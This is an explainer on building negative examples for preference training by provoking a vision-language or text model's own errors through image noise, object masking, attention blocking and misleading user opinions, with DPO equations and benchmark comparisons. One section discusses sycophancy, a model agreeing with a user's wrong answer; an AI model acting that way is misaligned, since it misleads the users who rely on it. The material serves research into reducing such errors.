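# Eliciting a model's own biased errors for use as negative training examples

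## What is an elicited negative, and why train on one?

Vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in words, sometimes name objects that are not in the picture. *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) induces this error by adding noise to the image. In one example, the picture contains a knife and a plate, and the model continues the words "there are a knife and". At some noise levels "fork" becomes more likely than "plate", probably because knives and forks appear together so often in the model's training text. The paper's training method, POVID, pairs such wrong answers with correct descriptions of the same picture and trains the model to favour the correct ones.

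The wrong answer in such a pair is an elicited negative, a response that a researcher provokes from a model to train the model against it. This response is the model's default, meaning what it tends to say when it lacks or ignores the relevant evidence. The change that provokes the default, here the noise, is the eliciting condition. For text, a researcher can show the model only part of a document it has to summarise, or have the user announce a wrong answer before the model answers a quiz question. Most errors that researchers provoke this way are hallucinations, statements that the image, the document or the facts do not support.

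### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers to it, one chosen and one rejected. In the standard method, a model writes both answers and people mark the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older way to use these marks, trains a separate reward model to predict them and then trains the language model to score well on the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), showed how to train the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. DPO is still a common choice for reducing hallucination. Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, used it so that their results would be comparable with other recent work.

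For a single pair the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\big[\Delta(y_w \mid x) - \Delta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

and training minimises its average over all pairs. Here $x$ is the prompt, including the image if there is one, $y_w$ is the chosen ("winning") response and $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole response $y$ after the prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, gives to the same response. The logarithms are natural ones, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how firmly training holds the model to its starting point. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, put the usual range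 at 0.03 to 0.1.

$\Delta(y \mid x)$ is $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ minus $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is the change in a response's log-probability since training began. To get $m$, which we call the margin, we subtract the rejected response's change from the chosen response's change and multiply by $\beta$. Before training, both changes are zero, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693.

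Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the chosen response's log-probability by 2, making it about seven times as likely as before, and lowered the rejected one's by 3, making it about a twentieth as likely. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.622, the loss is 0.474.

How hard the pair still pulls on the model is a separate matter, and for elicited negatives it is the more important one. The gradient, which Rafailov and colleagues also derived, is

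$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

The bracketed term raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ weights this update. It is 0.5 at the start and 0.378 at a margin of 0.5. If the rejected response's log-probability falls by 50 while the chosen one's stays the same, the margin is 5 and the weight is about 0.007, roughly one seventy-fifth of its starting value. The pair then has almost no further effect on training, even though the model is no more likely to give the right answer than before.

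A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so a fall of 0.5 per token over a hundred tokens adds up to a fall of 50. If a rejected response has an easily detected feature, such as garbled grammar, its log-probability can fall that far quickly without the model having learned anything about plates.

### Where rejected responses come from

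The effect of training on a rejected response depends largely on who wrote it. A response is on-policy if the model in training produced it in its current state, and off-policy if it came from another model, a person or an older version. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, use a looser test and count any response as on-policy if the starting model gives it more than some small probability. They argue that DPO can hardly learn an off-policy chosen response, because an update that greatly raises its log-probability also pushes the weight DPO gives that example towards zero, while the response is still far too improbable for the model ever to produce. The strictest form of the argument assumes a starting probability of zero, which never quite happens because a language model gives every string some probability, so the practical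 problem is the shrinking weight. Training on an off-policy rejected response can also be ineffective, because making a response rarer changes nothing that users see if the model was never going to produce it.

Ranking is the most familiar source of pairs. Models write several answers and a judge picks a better and a worse one. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024) compares public image datasets, including LLaVA-RLHF, which has 10,000 pairs ranked by people, and VLFeedback, which has 80,000 ranked by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model. The answers are on-policy when they come from the model being trained. But ranking needs a capable judge for every pair, and if both answers contain the same hallucination, the pair does nothing to discourage it. Yang and colleagues think this is why ranking methods need so much data and several rounds of training.

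A variant replaces the judge with an editor, who corrects the model's answer and keeps the original as the rejected response, so the error is one the model actually made. The editor still has to read and correct every answer, as people did for the 5,700 pairs in the RLHF-V dataset, and the corrected text is often off-policy.

Starting from a correct answer and having a stronger model write errors into it takes less work. In its first stage, before adding any noise, POVID uses GPT-4V to rewrite 17,000 correct answers, adding objects that often appear with those in the picture or changing colours and relations. Nobody has to judge which answer in each pair is wrong, because the errors were added deliberately. Yang and colleagues object that these errors are GPT-4V's, so training on them doesn't correct the model's own.

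The objection is reasonable, but POVID's own results do not support it well. On CHAIR$_S$, which measures how often captions mention objects that are not there, the untrained model scored 66.8. Training on the written-in errors alone lowered the score to 39.6, training on the noise-elicited errors alone lowered it to 50.4, and training on both lowered it to 31.8. POVID normally makes three passes over the data with the written-in errors and only one with the elicited errors, which may explain part of the gap between the two.

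Elicitation needs a correct answer to serve as the chosen response, but it doesn't need a judge or a stronger model. Instruction-tuning datasets already contain plenty of correct answers, and Amirloo and colleagues built their elicited pairs entirely from such data. Setting the strength of the eliciting condition takes work. If it is too weak, the supposed error is often a good answer, and if it is too strong, the result is so absurd that the model immediately tells it apart from the correct one. In *SCOPE*, Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) saw training go wrong when the condition was too weak and achieve very little when it was too strong.

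Elicitation would be unnecessary if a model's errors were easy to find in its ordinary output. Duong and colleagues, who study faithfulness (how well an answer is supported by the material supplied with the question), say the ideal would be to run the model normally and pick out the unfaithful samples. They turned to elicitation because automatic detection is difficult and human annotation is expensive.

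*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) illustrates the difficulty by testing 22 detection methods on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from retrieved documents under normal conditions and that human experts then checked. Every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly picked error above a randomly picked correct answer, so 0.5 amounts to guessing. Most of the methods use a model's internal activity, so the result is weaker evidence about how well a strong model would do by checking the answer against the document. On HaluBench, another set of freely generated answers, two detectors trained on labelled examples reached about 0.91. Detection can therefore work, but it is hard to know in advance where it will.

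Where a good judge is available, ranking seems to work better. Nam and Jeong compare methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model that much of this research uses, by the share of its responses that contain invented objects. The share was 51.3% for the untrained model and 31.6% with POVID. It fell to 8.6% with RLAIF-V, which has a judge rank the model's own samples, and to 4.0% with Nam and Jeong's method, in which a much larger model picks the better and worse of several samples. The methods differ in much more than the source of their pairs, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that elicitation is mainly attractive to people without a judge they trust.

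The rejected response may not matter much in the first place. Pan and colleagues trained a model on pairs whose quality they controlled and scored it on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation. When they kept the best chosen responses and varied the rejected ones, the score ranged only from 33.6 to 36.5. When they kept the worst rejected responses and improved the chosen ones, it rose from 25.8 to 36.5. DPO with rejected responses sampled from the model during training scored 37.6, while fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone scored 35.8.

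Mathematically, the near-tie arises because an unselected sample is a random draw from the model's output distribution. If training pushes down each possible answer in proportion to how often the model produces it, the pushes cancel on average, and to a first approximation only the pull towards the chosen response remains.

This is also the best argument for eliciting errors. The eliciting condition makes one kind of mistake more common than it would be in ordinary sampling, so the pushes no longer cancel for that mistake and the rejected response adds something to training. Pan and colleagues graded responses by overall quality and did not test invented objects in images, so their experiments leave open how much it adds. They do show that an elicited negative has to beat fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone.

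### Removing the condition or keeping it

Once the model has produced its error, the researcher has to decide which prompt goes into the loss. In the knife-and-fork example, the obvious choice is to remove the noise, so that the prompt $x$ is the clean image and the model learns to prefer "plate" to "fork" when the plate is clearly visible. Nam and Jeong also use different prompts for generating responses and for training, but they add a helpful description of the image's contents rather than a provocation. The description shapes the candidate responses, and they leave it out of the prompts for both the model and the reference model during DPO.

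For sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the cost of accuracy, the training prompt keeps the cue that elicited the error. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) put multiple-choice questions to several of Google's models. In one example, the user asks what 2+2 is and adds "I like answer A", where A is 5. The DPO version of their training computes the loss on the prompt with the opinion. The chosen response is the model's answer to the plain question, and the rejected response is its answer to the prompt with the opinion. Irpan and colleagues generate both responses afresh from the model being trained, because answers from an older, weaker model can make a newer one worse.

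The two treatments differ because noise destroys the evidence in the picture, while a user's opinion leaves the question and the options intact, so the right answer stays right. Training a model on a badly degraded picture with "plate" as the right answer would teach it to name objects that aren't visible, which is the habit the training should break. Users will also keep volunteering opinions after training ends, but few will submit photographs with added diffusion noise.

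Removing the condition that elicited an error can make the negative off-policy by Yang and colleagues' test, even though the model produced it itself. The model said "fork" when given a noisy image, but may be very unlikely to say it when given the clean one. The negative's weight can then collapse, just as it would for text from another source. Amirloo and colleagues suspect something similar in POVID's noise stage, which builds the wrong answer one token at a time and can leave nonsensical phrases that the model would hardly have produced anyway. Keeping the condition in the prompt avoids this problem, because the rejected response is what the model actually says to that prompt. However, the training may then be too narrow, so that the model stops agreeing with "I like answer A" but still gives in just as easily to other forms of pressure.

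POVID is hard to classify because two versions of its loss have been reported. The loss in Zhou and colleagues' paper scores the chosen response under the original image but the elicited one under the noisy image, so it lowers the probability of "fork" given the noisy image. Amirloo and colleagues give a different loss, which they attribute to POVID's public code, that scores both responses under the original image. Only the second version trains without the noisy image, so the two do not teach the model quite the same thing.

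### Two assumptions

The method rests on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that elicited errors resemble the errors a model makes in ordinary use. In *Mycelium*, a study of benchmarks for hallucination detectors, Belikova and Rykov (2026) class elicited errors as "semi-natural". The errors are genuine model output, but a collection of them overrepresents the kinds of error that the eliciting condition induces, so they warn against treating it as an unbiased sample. Their warning concerns testing detectors, but it also applies to training. Noise might produce many wrong guesses about what lies beside the knife but hardly any mistakes in counting. A model trained on those pairs would get little practice in avoiding counting mistakes.

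The other assumption is that the loss acts on the error and not on a surface artefact, a feature such as odd wording or unusual length that marks the rejected response as tampered with. Nothing in DPO guarantees this. Pan and colleagues work out where training would end up if chosen and rejected responses were independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

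All that counts in the formula is how much more common a response is on one side than on the other, not whether it is true. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that ratio is raised to the power of 10, so a response twice as common among the rejected as among the chosen would end up about a thousand times less likely, relative to one equally common in both. Real training stops far short of that point, and elicited negatives tend to copy much of the chosen response, so the draws are not independent. But the direction of the effect should be the same, whether the rejected responses stand out by a false claim or by a clumsy phrase.

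Constructed data often contains clumsy phrasing and other signs that give away the wrong answers. On HaluEval, a benchmark whose wrong answers ChatGPT wrote on request, Hussain and Kantarcioglu got an AUROC of 0.98 from a crude comparison of wording alone. An elicited negative tends to share the style of the model being trained because that model wrote it, but working from a damaged input can leave other traces. Duong and colleagues say a good negative should be as fluent as the model's normal output and mostly consistent with the source. Amirloo and colleagues automatically measure how similar in meaning the rejected response is to the chosen one, and have the model try again if the two are nearly the same. This check catches rejected responses that merely reword the right answer, but it misses those that are both wrong and oddly phrased, from which the model may learn to avoid only the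 odd phrasing.

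## How does damaging the image draw out a vision model's guesses?

A vision-language model usually has three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a small connecting network converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer one token at a time. Developers train the language model on text alone before they attach it to the vision encoder, so it learns which words go together before it receives any pictures. It is also much larger than the vision encoder. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the language model has about 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and the vision encoder has 0.3 billion. Joint training on pictures and text then connects the parts, but Zhou and colleagues argue that the connection is imperfect. A model can invent objects even when its vision encoder has captured the picture well and its language model is accurate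 about facts.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, use Bayes' rule to separate what the picture contributes from what the language habit contributes. Let $z=1$ mean that the model claims an object is present and $z=0$ that it does not, with $x$ the text so far and $v$ the picture. Then

$$\log \frac{p(z=1 \mid x,v)}{p(z=0 \mid x,v)} = \log \frac{p(v \mid z=1,x)}{p(v \mid z=0,x)} + \log \frac{p(z=1 \mid x)}{p(z=0 \mid x)}$$

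The first term on the right is the visual evidence, and the second is the default, or how strongly the text alone suggests the object. Suppose the model is describing a kitchen, and the text makes a sink nine times as likely as no sink. The default is log 9, or about 2.2. A clear picture of a kitchen without a sink might contribute −4, for a total of −1.8, and the model would mention a sink only 14% of the time. If damage makes the picture uninformative, the evidence term falls to zero in magnitude, the total rises to 2.2, and the model mentions a sink 90% of the time. No model computes the two terms separately, but the formula explains why damaging a picture exposes a habit that a clear picture would suppress.

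### How POVID makes its noisy negatives

POVID damages the picture with the random noise that diffusion models, a type of image generator, learn to remove. After $k$ steps of noise the picture is

$$x(k) = \sqrt{\bar{\xi}_k}\, x + \sqrt{1-\bar{\xi}_k}\, \epsilon, \qquad \bar{\xi}_k = \prod_{i=0}^{k} \xi_i$$

where $x$ is now the original picture and $\epsilon$ is pure random noise. Every $\xi_i$ lies between 0 and 1, so their product $\bar{\xi}_k$ shrinks with each step. When it reaches 0.75, the formula multiplies the picture by 0.87 and the noise by 0.5. At 0.1 the picture's weight is 0.32 and the noise's is 0.95.

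Only a narrow range of noise levels is useful. In the knife-and-plate example, "fork" overtakes "plate" as the noise increases, but with still more noise, "pixel" overtakes both. "Pixel" is useless as a negative because it fairly describes a visibly grainy picture, and a model doesn't need training to avoid saying it about a clean photograph. Zhou and colleagues advise keeping the noise low enough that a person can still easily recognise the picture, and they set the number of steps to 500. The best level probably varies between pictures, since a fork disappears into noise sooner than a bus does.

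The model doesn't write a free description of the noisy picture. It predicts one token at a time, and before each prediction it receives the *correct* answer up to that point:

$$y^{n}_{l,i} = \arg\max_{t}\; \pi_\theta(t \mid x^{n}, y_{w,<i})$$

Here $x^n$ is the noisy picture, $y_{w,<i}$ is the correct answer before position $i$, and the rejected response consists of the most likely token $t$ at each position. Suppose the correct answer is "a knife and a plate of pasta". After "a knife and a", the model predicts "fork". For the next position, it receives "a knife and a plate", with the correct word in place of "fork", and predicts "of" and then "pasta".

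This keeps the rejected response close to the chosen one, so the two differ mostly in the guesses. But the combined predictions read "a knife and a fork of pasta", the kind of nonsensical phrase that Amirloo and colleagues suspected in POVID's negatives.

POVID produces these negatives afresh during training, so they follow the model's habits as those change. In its second stage it combines them with the errors that GPT-4V wrote into correct answers:

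$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\alpha\,\Delta(y_w \mid x) - \beta_1\,\Delta(y_l^{t} \mid x) - \beta_2\,\Delta(y_l^{n} \mid x^{n})\big)$$

As in the DPO loss, $\Delta$ is the change in a response's log-probability since training began. The response $y_l^t$ contains errors that GPT-4V added, $y_l^n$ comes from the noisy picture, and $\alpha$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set the weight of each term. Because both rejected responses share a margin inside one logistic function, a steep fall in the probability of either one shrinks the training weight on both. For example, in the response for a picture of two men in a boat, GPT-4V added fishing poles that weren't there. If the model quickly learns to avoid mentioning the poles, it may learn little from its own guess about the noisy version of that picture.

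### What the noise added

Zhou and colleagues tested the two sources of error separately on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Their main measure, CHAIR, has two versions. CHAIR$_S$ is the percentage of captions with at least one invented object, and CHAIR$_I$ is the percentage of all named objects that are invented. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. MM-Vet tests general ability in recognition, knowledge, reading text, spatial awareness, writing and mathematics.

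| Errors used in training | CHAIR$_S$ (lower is better) | CHAIR$_I$ (lower is better) | POPE (higher is better) | MM-Vet (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 12.7 | 85.90 | 30.5 |
| From noise | 50.4 | 9.6 | 85.19 | 30.7 |
| Written by GPT-4V | 39.6 | 6.3 | 86.04 | 30.9 |
| Both | 31.8 | 5.4 | 86.90 | 31.8 |

Noise alone cut the share of captions with invented objects by about a quarter, and adding it to GPT-4V's errors lowered that share by another 7.8 points. The paper says that image distortion improves performance on all benchmarks, but POPE fell slightly, from 85.90 to 85.19. MM-Vet also appears to fall in the paper's ablation (its test of each component on its own), which lists the untrained model at 31.2. That figure is probably a copying mistake, because all four general-ability scores in the row match those of a different model elsewhere in the paper. The main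 results give the untrained model 30.5, as in the table above, and noise produced a tiny gain over that score.

CHAIR scores may have improved without POPE scores improving because CHAIR counts only the objects that a caption mentions. A model can lower its CHAIR score by describing less of the picture, but that doesn't help it answer POPE's yes-or-no questions. The ablation can't rule this out because it doesn't measure how many real objects the captions covered. Amirloo and colleagues later re-tested the noise independently, alongside a method that blocks attention to the image.

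CHAIR scores also depend on the test set-up. LLaVA-1.5-7B, without further training, has a CHAIR$_S$ of 66.8 in Zhou and colleagues' paper and 52.7 in Yang, Guo and colleagues', so only comparisons within a paper mean much.

### Masking one object

Noise over the whole picture hides the knife, the plate and the table alike, so the researcher has little control over which guess the model makes. A mask over a single object gives more control. *Stop learning it all to mitigate visual hallucination* (Yoon, Song and Park, 2025) uses such masks in a method called TL-DPO, but takes its wrong answers from the model's responses to undamaged pictures. GPT-4 picks out the wrong answers and corrects them, and training compares only the words that changed. If the model reads a clock as 11:20 when it shows 15:26, only the two times enter the loss.

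The mask belongs to a second loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_c = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid m, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid m, q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid \tilde{m}, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid \tilde{m}, q)}\right)$$

Both terms contain the same question $q$ and corrected answer $y_r$, but $m$ is the original picture and $\tilde{m}$ is the picture with the clock face masked. Training makes "15:26" more likely when the clock is visible than when it is hidden. Visual Genome, a collection of labelled images, marks objects with rectangles called bounding boxes. The masks follow these boxes, so placing them takes no extra judgement.

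On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the mask loss alone lowered CHAIR$_S$ from 66.8 to 32.4 but also lowered POPE from 85.90 to 84.40, the same pattern as POVID's noise. Training only on the model's own corrected mistakes did much better, with a CHAIR$_S$ of 14.6 and a POPE score of 89.64. When Yoon and colleagues combined the two, both hallucination measures were worse than with the corrected mistakes alone, with CHAIR$_S$ rising to 20.1 and POPE falling to 86.95. The combination did help on MMBench, a general test, where the score rose from 62.4 to 67.8.

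Yang, Guo and colleagues offer a likely reason. If a correct answer mentions a tower and its clock, masking the clock leaves the tower visible, but the loss still makes the whole answer less likely for the masked picture. The model therefore also learns to leave out things that are visible. They added a loss of this kind, using their own masked pictures, to SENTINEL, an existing method that trains on single sentences. CHAIR$_S$ fell from 5.5 to 1.5, but scores on all four general tests also fell, by between 0.4 and 1.4 points. They attribute this partly to shorter and more cautious descriptions.

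### Removing what the scene implies

In HII-DPO, the masked picture provokes the wrong answer. An object detector, GroundingDINO, first looks for objects from 80 common categories. The software masks one kind of object, runs the detector again, and repeats this until the detector no longer finds it. The model to be trained then describes the masked picture ten times. HII-DPO keeps the picture only if at least five descriptions name the missing object. Typical cases are bathrooms with the sink masked, waterfronts with the boats masked and railways with the train masked.

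To make the training pairs, the model describes the masked pictures sentence by sentence, and the detector checks every object it mentions. If the detector can't find an object that a sentence names, that sentence becomes the rejected response. The chosen response is another sentence that the same model wrote after the same opening, but the detector finds every object it names. The loss is computed for both sentences with the masked picture in the prompt. Keeping the damaged picture in the prompt is safer with masking than with noise, because leaving out the sink is correct when no sink is visible.

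On LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR$_S$ fell from 52.7 to 4.0, while POVID scored 33.4 in the same tests. MM-Vet rose from 31.0 to 33.8, but VQAv2, a test of general questions about pictures, fell from 78.5 to 77.8.

Most of the drop in invented objects doesn't depend on finding the scene's typical object. Masking random objects, without checking whether the model would name them anyway, already brought CHAIR$_S$ down to 9.3. Training on whole descriptions instead of single sentences gave 12.5, even with the carefully selected pictures. SENTINEL, from which HII-DPO takes its sentence-by-sentence approach, reached 5.5. Selecting the pictures helps, but the detector and the short, closely matched pairs seem to reduce invented objects more.

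Selection matters more on pictures that are especially likely to cause the error. Yang, Guo and colleagues collected about 800 masked pictures for which several models all named the missing object. LLaVA-1.5-7B named it in 68.6% of its descriptions with no further training, 37.2% after training with random masks, and 18.8% after training with selected pictures. The test favours HII-DPO because the test pictures were made by the same procedure as its training pictures, though from different photographs.

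In the same test, a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, wrongly said the masked object was visible only 3.6% of the time when asked directly, but named the object 47.0% of the time when asked for a description. The model could evidently tell from the picture that the object was missing, so its errors came from how it writes descriptions. HII-DPO training cut the 47.0% to 17.4%, but also lowered the model's MM-Vet score from 72.0 to 69.8.

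The method's main weakness is that masking an object hides it without removing it. If a blank patch covers the place where a bathroom's sink should be, there could well be a sink under it, so guessing that there is one is reasonable. The training may also partly teach the model to describe masks. In one of the paper's examples, the trained model describes a tree trunk "with the surrounding area being black", as if the mask were part of the scene. But the large fall in CHAIR$_S$ on ordinary pictures shows that the training did more than teach the model to describe masks.

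### Masking the answer and hiding the picture

A researcher can also control where a model guesses by masking part of the text. *Mitigating Low-Level Visual Hallucinations Requires Self-Awareness* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2025) blanks out parts of a correct answer and has a model fill the gaps without the image. The rest of the answer is unchanged, so the guesses appear only in the gaps. The questions are about image quality, such as blur, noise and lighting, rather than invented objects.

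The method also makes a third answer by writing "I don't know" in the gaps, and ranks it between the correct answer and the guess. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the full ranking:

$$P = \frac{e^{r_p}}{e^{r_p}+e^{r_d}+e^{r_n}} \times \frac{e^{r_d}}{e^{r_d}+e^{r_n}}$$

Each $r$ is $\beta$ times the change in an answer's log-probability since training began, with $p$ for the correct answer, $d$ for "I don't know" and $n$ for the guess. The first fraction is the probability of picking the correct answer out of all three, and the second is the probability of then picking "I don't know" over the guess. Before training, every $r$ is zero, so $P$ is 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6.

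Sun and colleagues don't describe any check that the guesses are wrong. This could be a problem for the 57,000 yes-or-no questions in their collection of about 200,000, because they balanced the answers between yes and no. If the gap covers the "yes" or "no", a blind guess will be right about half the time, and training will then penalize a correct answer.

They tested the method on a model built from LLaVA-OneVision-Chat-7B, with extra components for image quality. Its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 81.3%. But the model had also gone through ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers, and the gain depended heavily on this. With both kinds of training, accuracy rose by 9.8 points on yes-or-no questions, 7.0 on "what" questions and 8.4 on "how" questions. Without the fine-tuning, the gains were 2.6, 0.1 and 1.2 points. The paper doesn't include a run with fine-tuning alone, which would show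 whether the guesses added anything.

### Noise with an instruction to embellish

In *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) go back to adding noise to the whole picture, at levels that leave the scene recognisable, and combine it with a bad instruction that asks for objects that could plausibly be in the scene. The model describes each picture in four conditions: clean or noisy, with a plain prompt or the bad instruction. A model that adds a chair when given the bad instruction is doing as it was told, so the researchers can't count everything it adds as a mistake.

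They therefore split each description into phrases, give the model the clean picture, and ask it whether each phrase is accurate. On 3,407 samples, LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers agreed 87% of the time with the scoring tool of AMBER, a benchmark with labelled objects. The remaining errors may not be random, because a model biased towards describing a sink in every bathroom might also confirm the sink when asked. On Yang, Guo and colleagues' masked pictures, which are chosen to be difficult, the same model wrongly confirmed the missing object 52.2% of the time.

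A small, separate reward model then learns from the phrases and verdicts to score how well a phrase fits a picture, while LLaVA stays unchanged. As LLaVA writes, the reward model scores each new phrase, and if the score is too low, the system tries other opening words or steers more strongly towards the image. The system acts at the start of a phrase because invented objects are most common there. This lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 7.8 to 3.9 on AMBER's version of CHAIR, which measures the share of named objects that are invented. When the system waited until later in the phrase, the score was 6.1.

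The descriptions also covered slightly fewer of the real objects (48.2% instead of 51.0%), a small loss for halving the invented ones. The method includes no preference training of LLaVA, so it shows that provoked errors are useful for building a detector, but not how well these errors would work as rejected responses.

### Using the model's own weak spots

Sometimes a model attends to the right part of a picture and still gives the wrong answer. *P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds training pairs to address this weakness. It locates the region that matters for the question using the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. The chosen response is the model's answer when given the picture and a crop of that region, and the rejected response is its answer when the region is partly erased. The DPO loss scores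 both responses with the original picture as input.

A second kind of pair targets sensitivity to noise. The rejected response is the model's answer to a noisy picture. The chosen one comes from the clean picture, with a rule that favours words whose scores depend on seeing it clearly:

$$s = (1+\lambda)\, s_{\text{clean}} - \lambda\, s_{\text{noisy}}$$

Suppose $\lambda = 1$, "plate" scores 5 with the clean picture and 2 with the noisy one, and "fork" scores 4 with both. The rule raises "plate" to 8 but leaves "fork" at 4, because a word that the model would say regardless of the picture gains nothing. The lead of "plate" over "fork" grows from one point to four.

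For these pairs, the loss scores both responses given the noisy picture. This teaches the model to make out a grainy photograph if the noise is light, but to name things it can't see if the noise is heavy. The training seems to have improved how well the model reads moderately noisy pictures. At one moderate noise level, the trained model scored more than 4 points higher on POPE than LLaVA-1.5-7B without this training.

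Two filters keep only pairs in which both responses are fluent and the difference between their log-probabilities falls within a set range. Neither filter checks whether the chosen response is true. The model wrote that response too, so it can also contain invented details.

On ordinary pictures, P2-DPO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE score from 85.1 to 87.4 and cut the share of AMBER responses with a hallucination from 36.4% to 26.7%. Training with DPO on human-corrected answers from RLHF-V, the dataset that also supplied P2-DPO's questions, gave 86.4 and 34.5%. The size of the AMBER improvement is uncertain because the paper's ablation lists 29.3% for the full method instead of 26.7%, but both figures are lower than the 34.5% from human-corrected answers.

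### Blanket noise or targeted removal?

The same ablation compares noise with targeted damage on one model and one set of questions. With only the noise pairs, 34.7% of AMBER responses contained a hallucination, compared with 33.6% with only the erased-region pairs. Noise did slightly better on POPE, scoring 85.8 against 85.3 for erasure. Using both kinds of pair worked clearly better than using one, but the differences between the two are too small to favour either, especially as their chosen responses are also obtained differently.

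Hiding one object isolates a particular habit better than adding noise to the whole image. In terms of Bayes' rule, blanket noise pushes the visual evidence towards zero for every object at once. The model then produces whatever the sentence so far suggests, such as a fork, a wrong colour or a remark about pixels, and the researcher has to work out which habit was responsible. Hiding one object removes the evidence for that object only. If the model still names it in most of its descriptions, the researcher knows which object the model expects and which scene prompts that expectation.

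That precision limits HII-DPO to objects that its detector can find, in 80 categories, and the method has no obvious way to provoke a miscount or a wrong colour. Adding noise requires no detector or object labels, and could in principle bring out any of these errors.

The gap between HII-DPO's 4.0 and POVID's 33.4 can't be credited to removal alone. Random masking scored 9.3 with the same detector and sentence-level pairs as HII-DPO, and POVID used neither. None of these papers reports a fair comparison, which would put noisy pictures through HII-DPO's procedure and change nothing else.

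## How does blocking attention to the image work, and is it better than adding noise?

Bias-Driven Hallucination Sampling (BDHS), a method from Amirloo and colleagues at Apple, leaves the image's pixels unchanged but stops the language model from attending to most of the vision encoder's output. To compare this with noise, they replaced the attention blocking with noise and kept the rest of the procedure the same.

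### Hiding the picture inside the model

Each list of numbers that the vision encoder produces, called a vector, roughly corresponds to a small patch of the picture. For each vector $i$, BDHS draws a random number $\rho_i$ between 0 and 1 and compares it with a threshold:

$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \rho_i \ge \rho_{\text{th}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The language model can attend to an image vector only if that vector's $m_i$ is 1. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 reduces what the model can see from the whole picture to none of it. Amirloo and colleagues chose 0.99, which leaves about one vector in a hundred, or about 20 for a picture that takes up 2,000 vectors.

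The model used in these experiments, LLaVA-1.6-7B, represents pictures very redundantly. Its AnyRes technique encodes the picture once as a whole and again in enlarged tiles, so several vectors describe the same object. Amirloo and colleagues think this is why such high thresholds worked best, even with so few vectors left unblocked. A model with fewer and less repetitive vectors might need a lower threshold.

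One of their examples asks for the street names on a sign, which are Telegraph Hill and Greenwich Road. With the 0.99 mask, the model answered "Broadway" and "Spring Street". With the picture fully blocked, it answered "Main Street" and "Elm Street", which are plainly defaults, the most likely names on an American street sign. When the researchers used 500 steps of noise instead, the model replied that the picture was too blurry to read, whereas blocking creates no blur for the model to mention.

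At 300 steps, the model still recognised Big Ben in another photograph, so there was no error to train on, but it already called the street sign blurry.

### Leaving the correct answer and rejoining it

If the masked model wrote a whole description freely, the result could have almost nothing in common with the correct one, and DPO would have many irrelevant differences to learn from. BDHS therefore keeps the model close to the correct answer. It cuts each sentence of that answer at a random point, keeps the first part, and has the masked model write the rest up to the full stop:

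$$\tilde{y}_{k,2} \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid \tilde{x},\, y_{<k},\, y_{k,1})$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the question with the masked picture, $y_{<k}$ is the correct text before sentence $k$, and $y_{k,1}$ is the part of sentence $k$ that BDHS keeps. For the next sentence, the model again receives the correct text, without the wrong ending it just wrote.

In the Big Ben example, the correct answer names the clock tower and places it in London. When the cut fell after "The subject of the image is", the model with the 0.99 mask described "a tall, narrow tower with a pointed roof" and took it for a church steeple. This error is useful because it is close to what the picture shows. With every vector blocked, the model wrote "a person's hand holding a smartphone", which has nothing to do with the picture.

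Suppose the real one-sentence answer continued, "A red bus is passing in front of it." The model would then receive the correct sentence about Big Ben and perhaps the words "A red", and might add "telephone box stands beside it". BDHS would join the steeple sentence and the telephone-box sentence into one rejected response.

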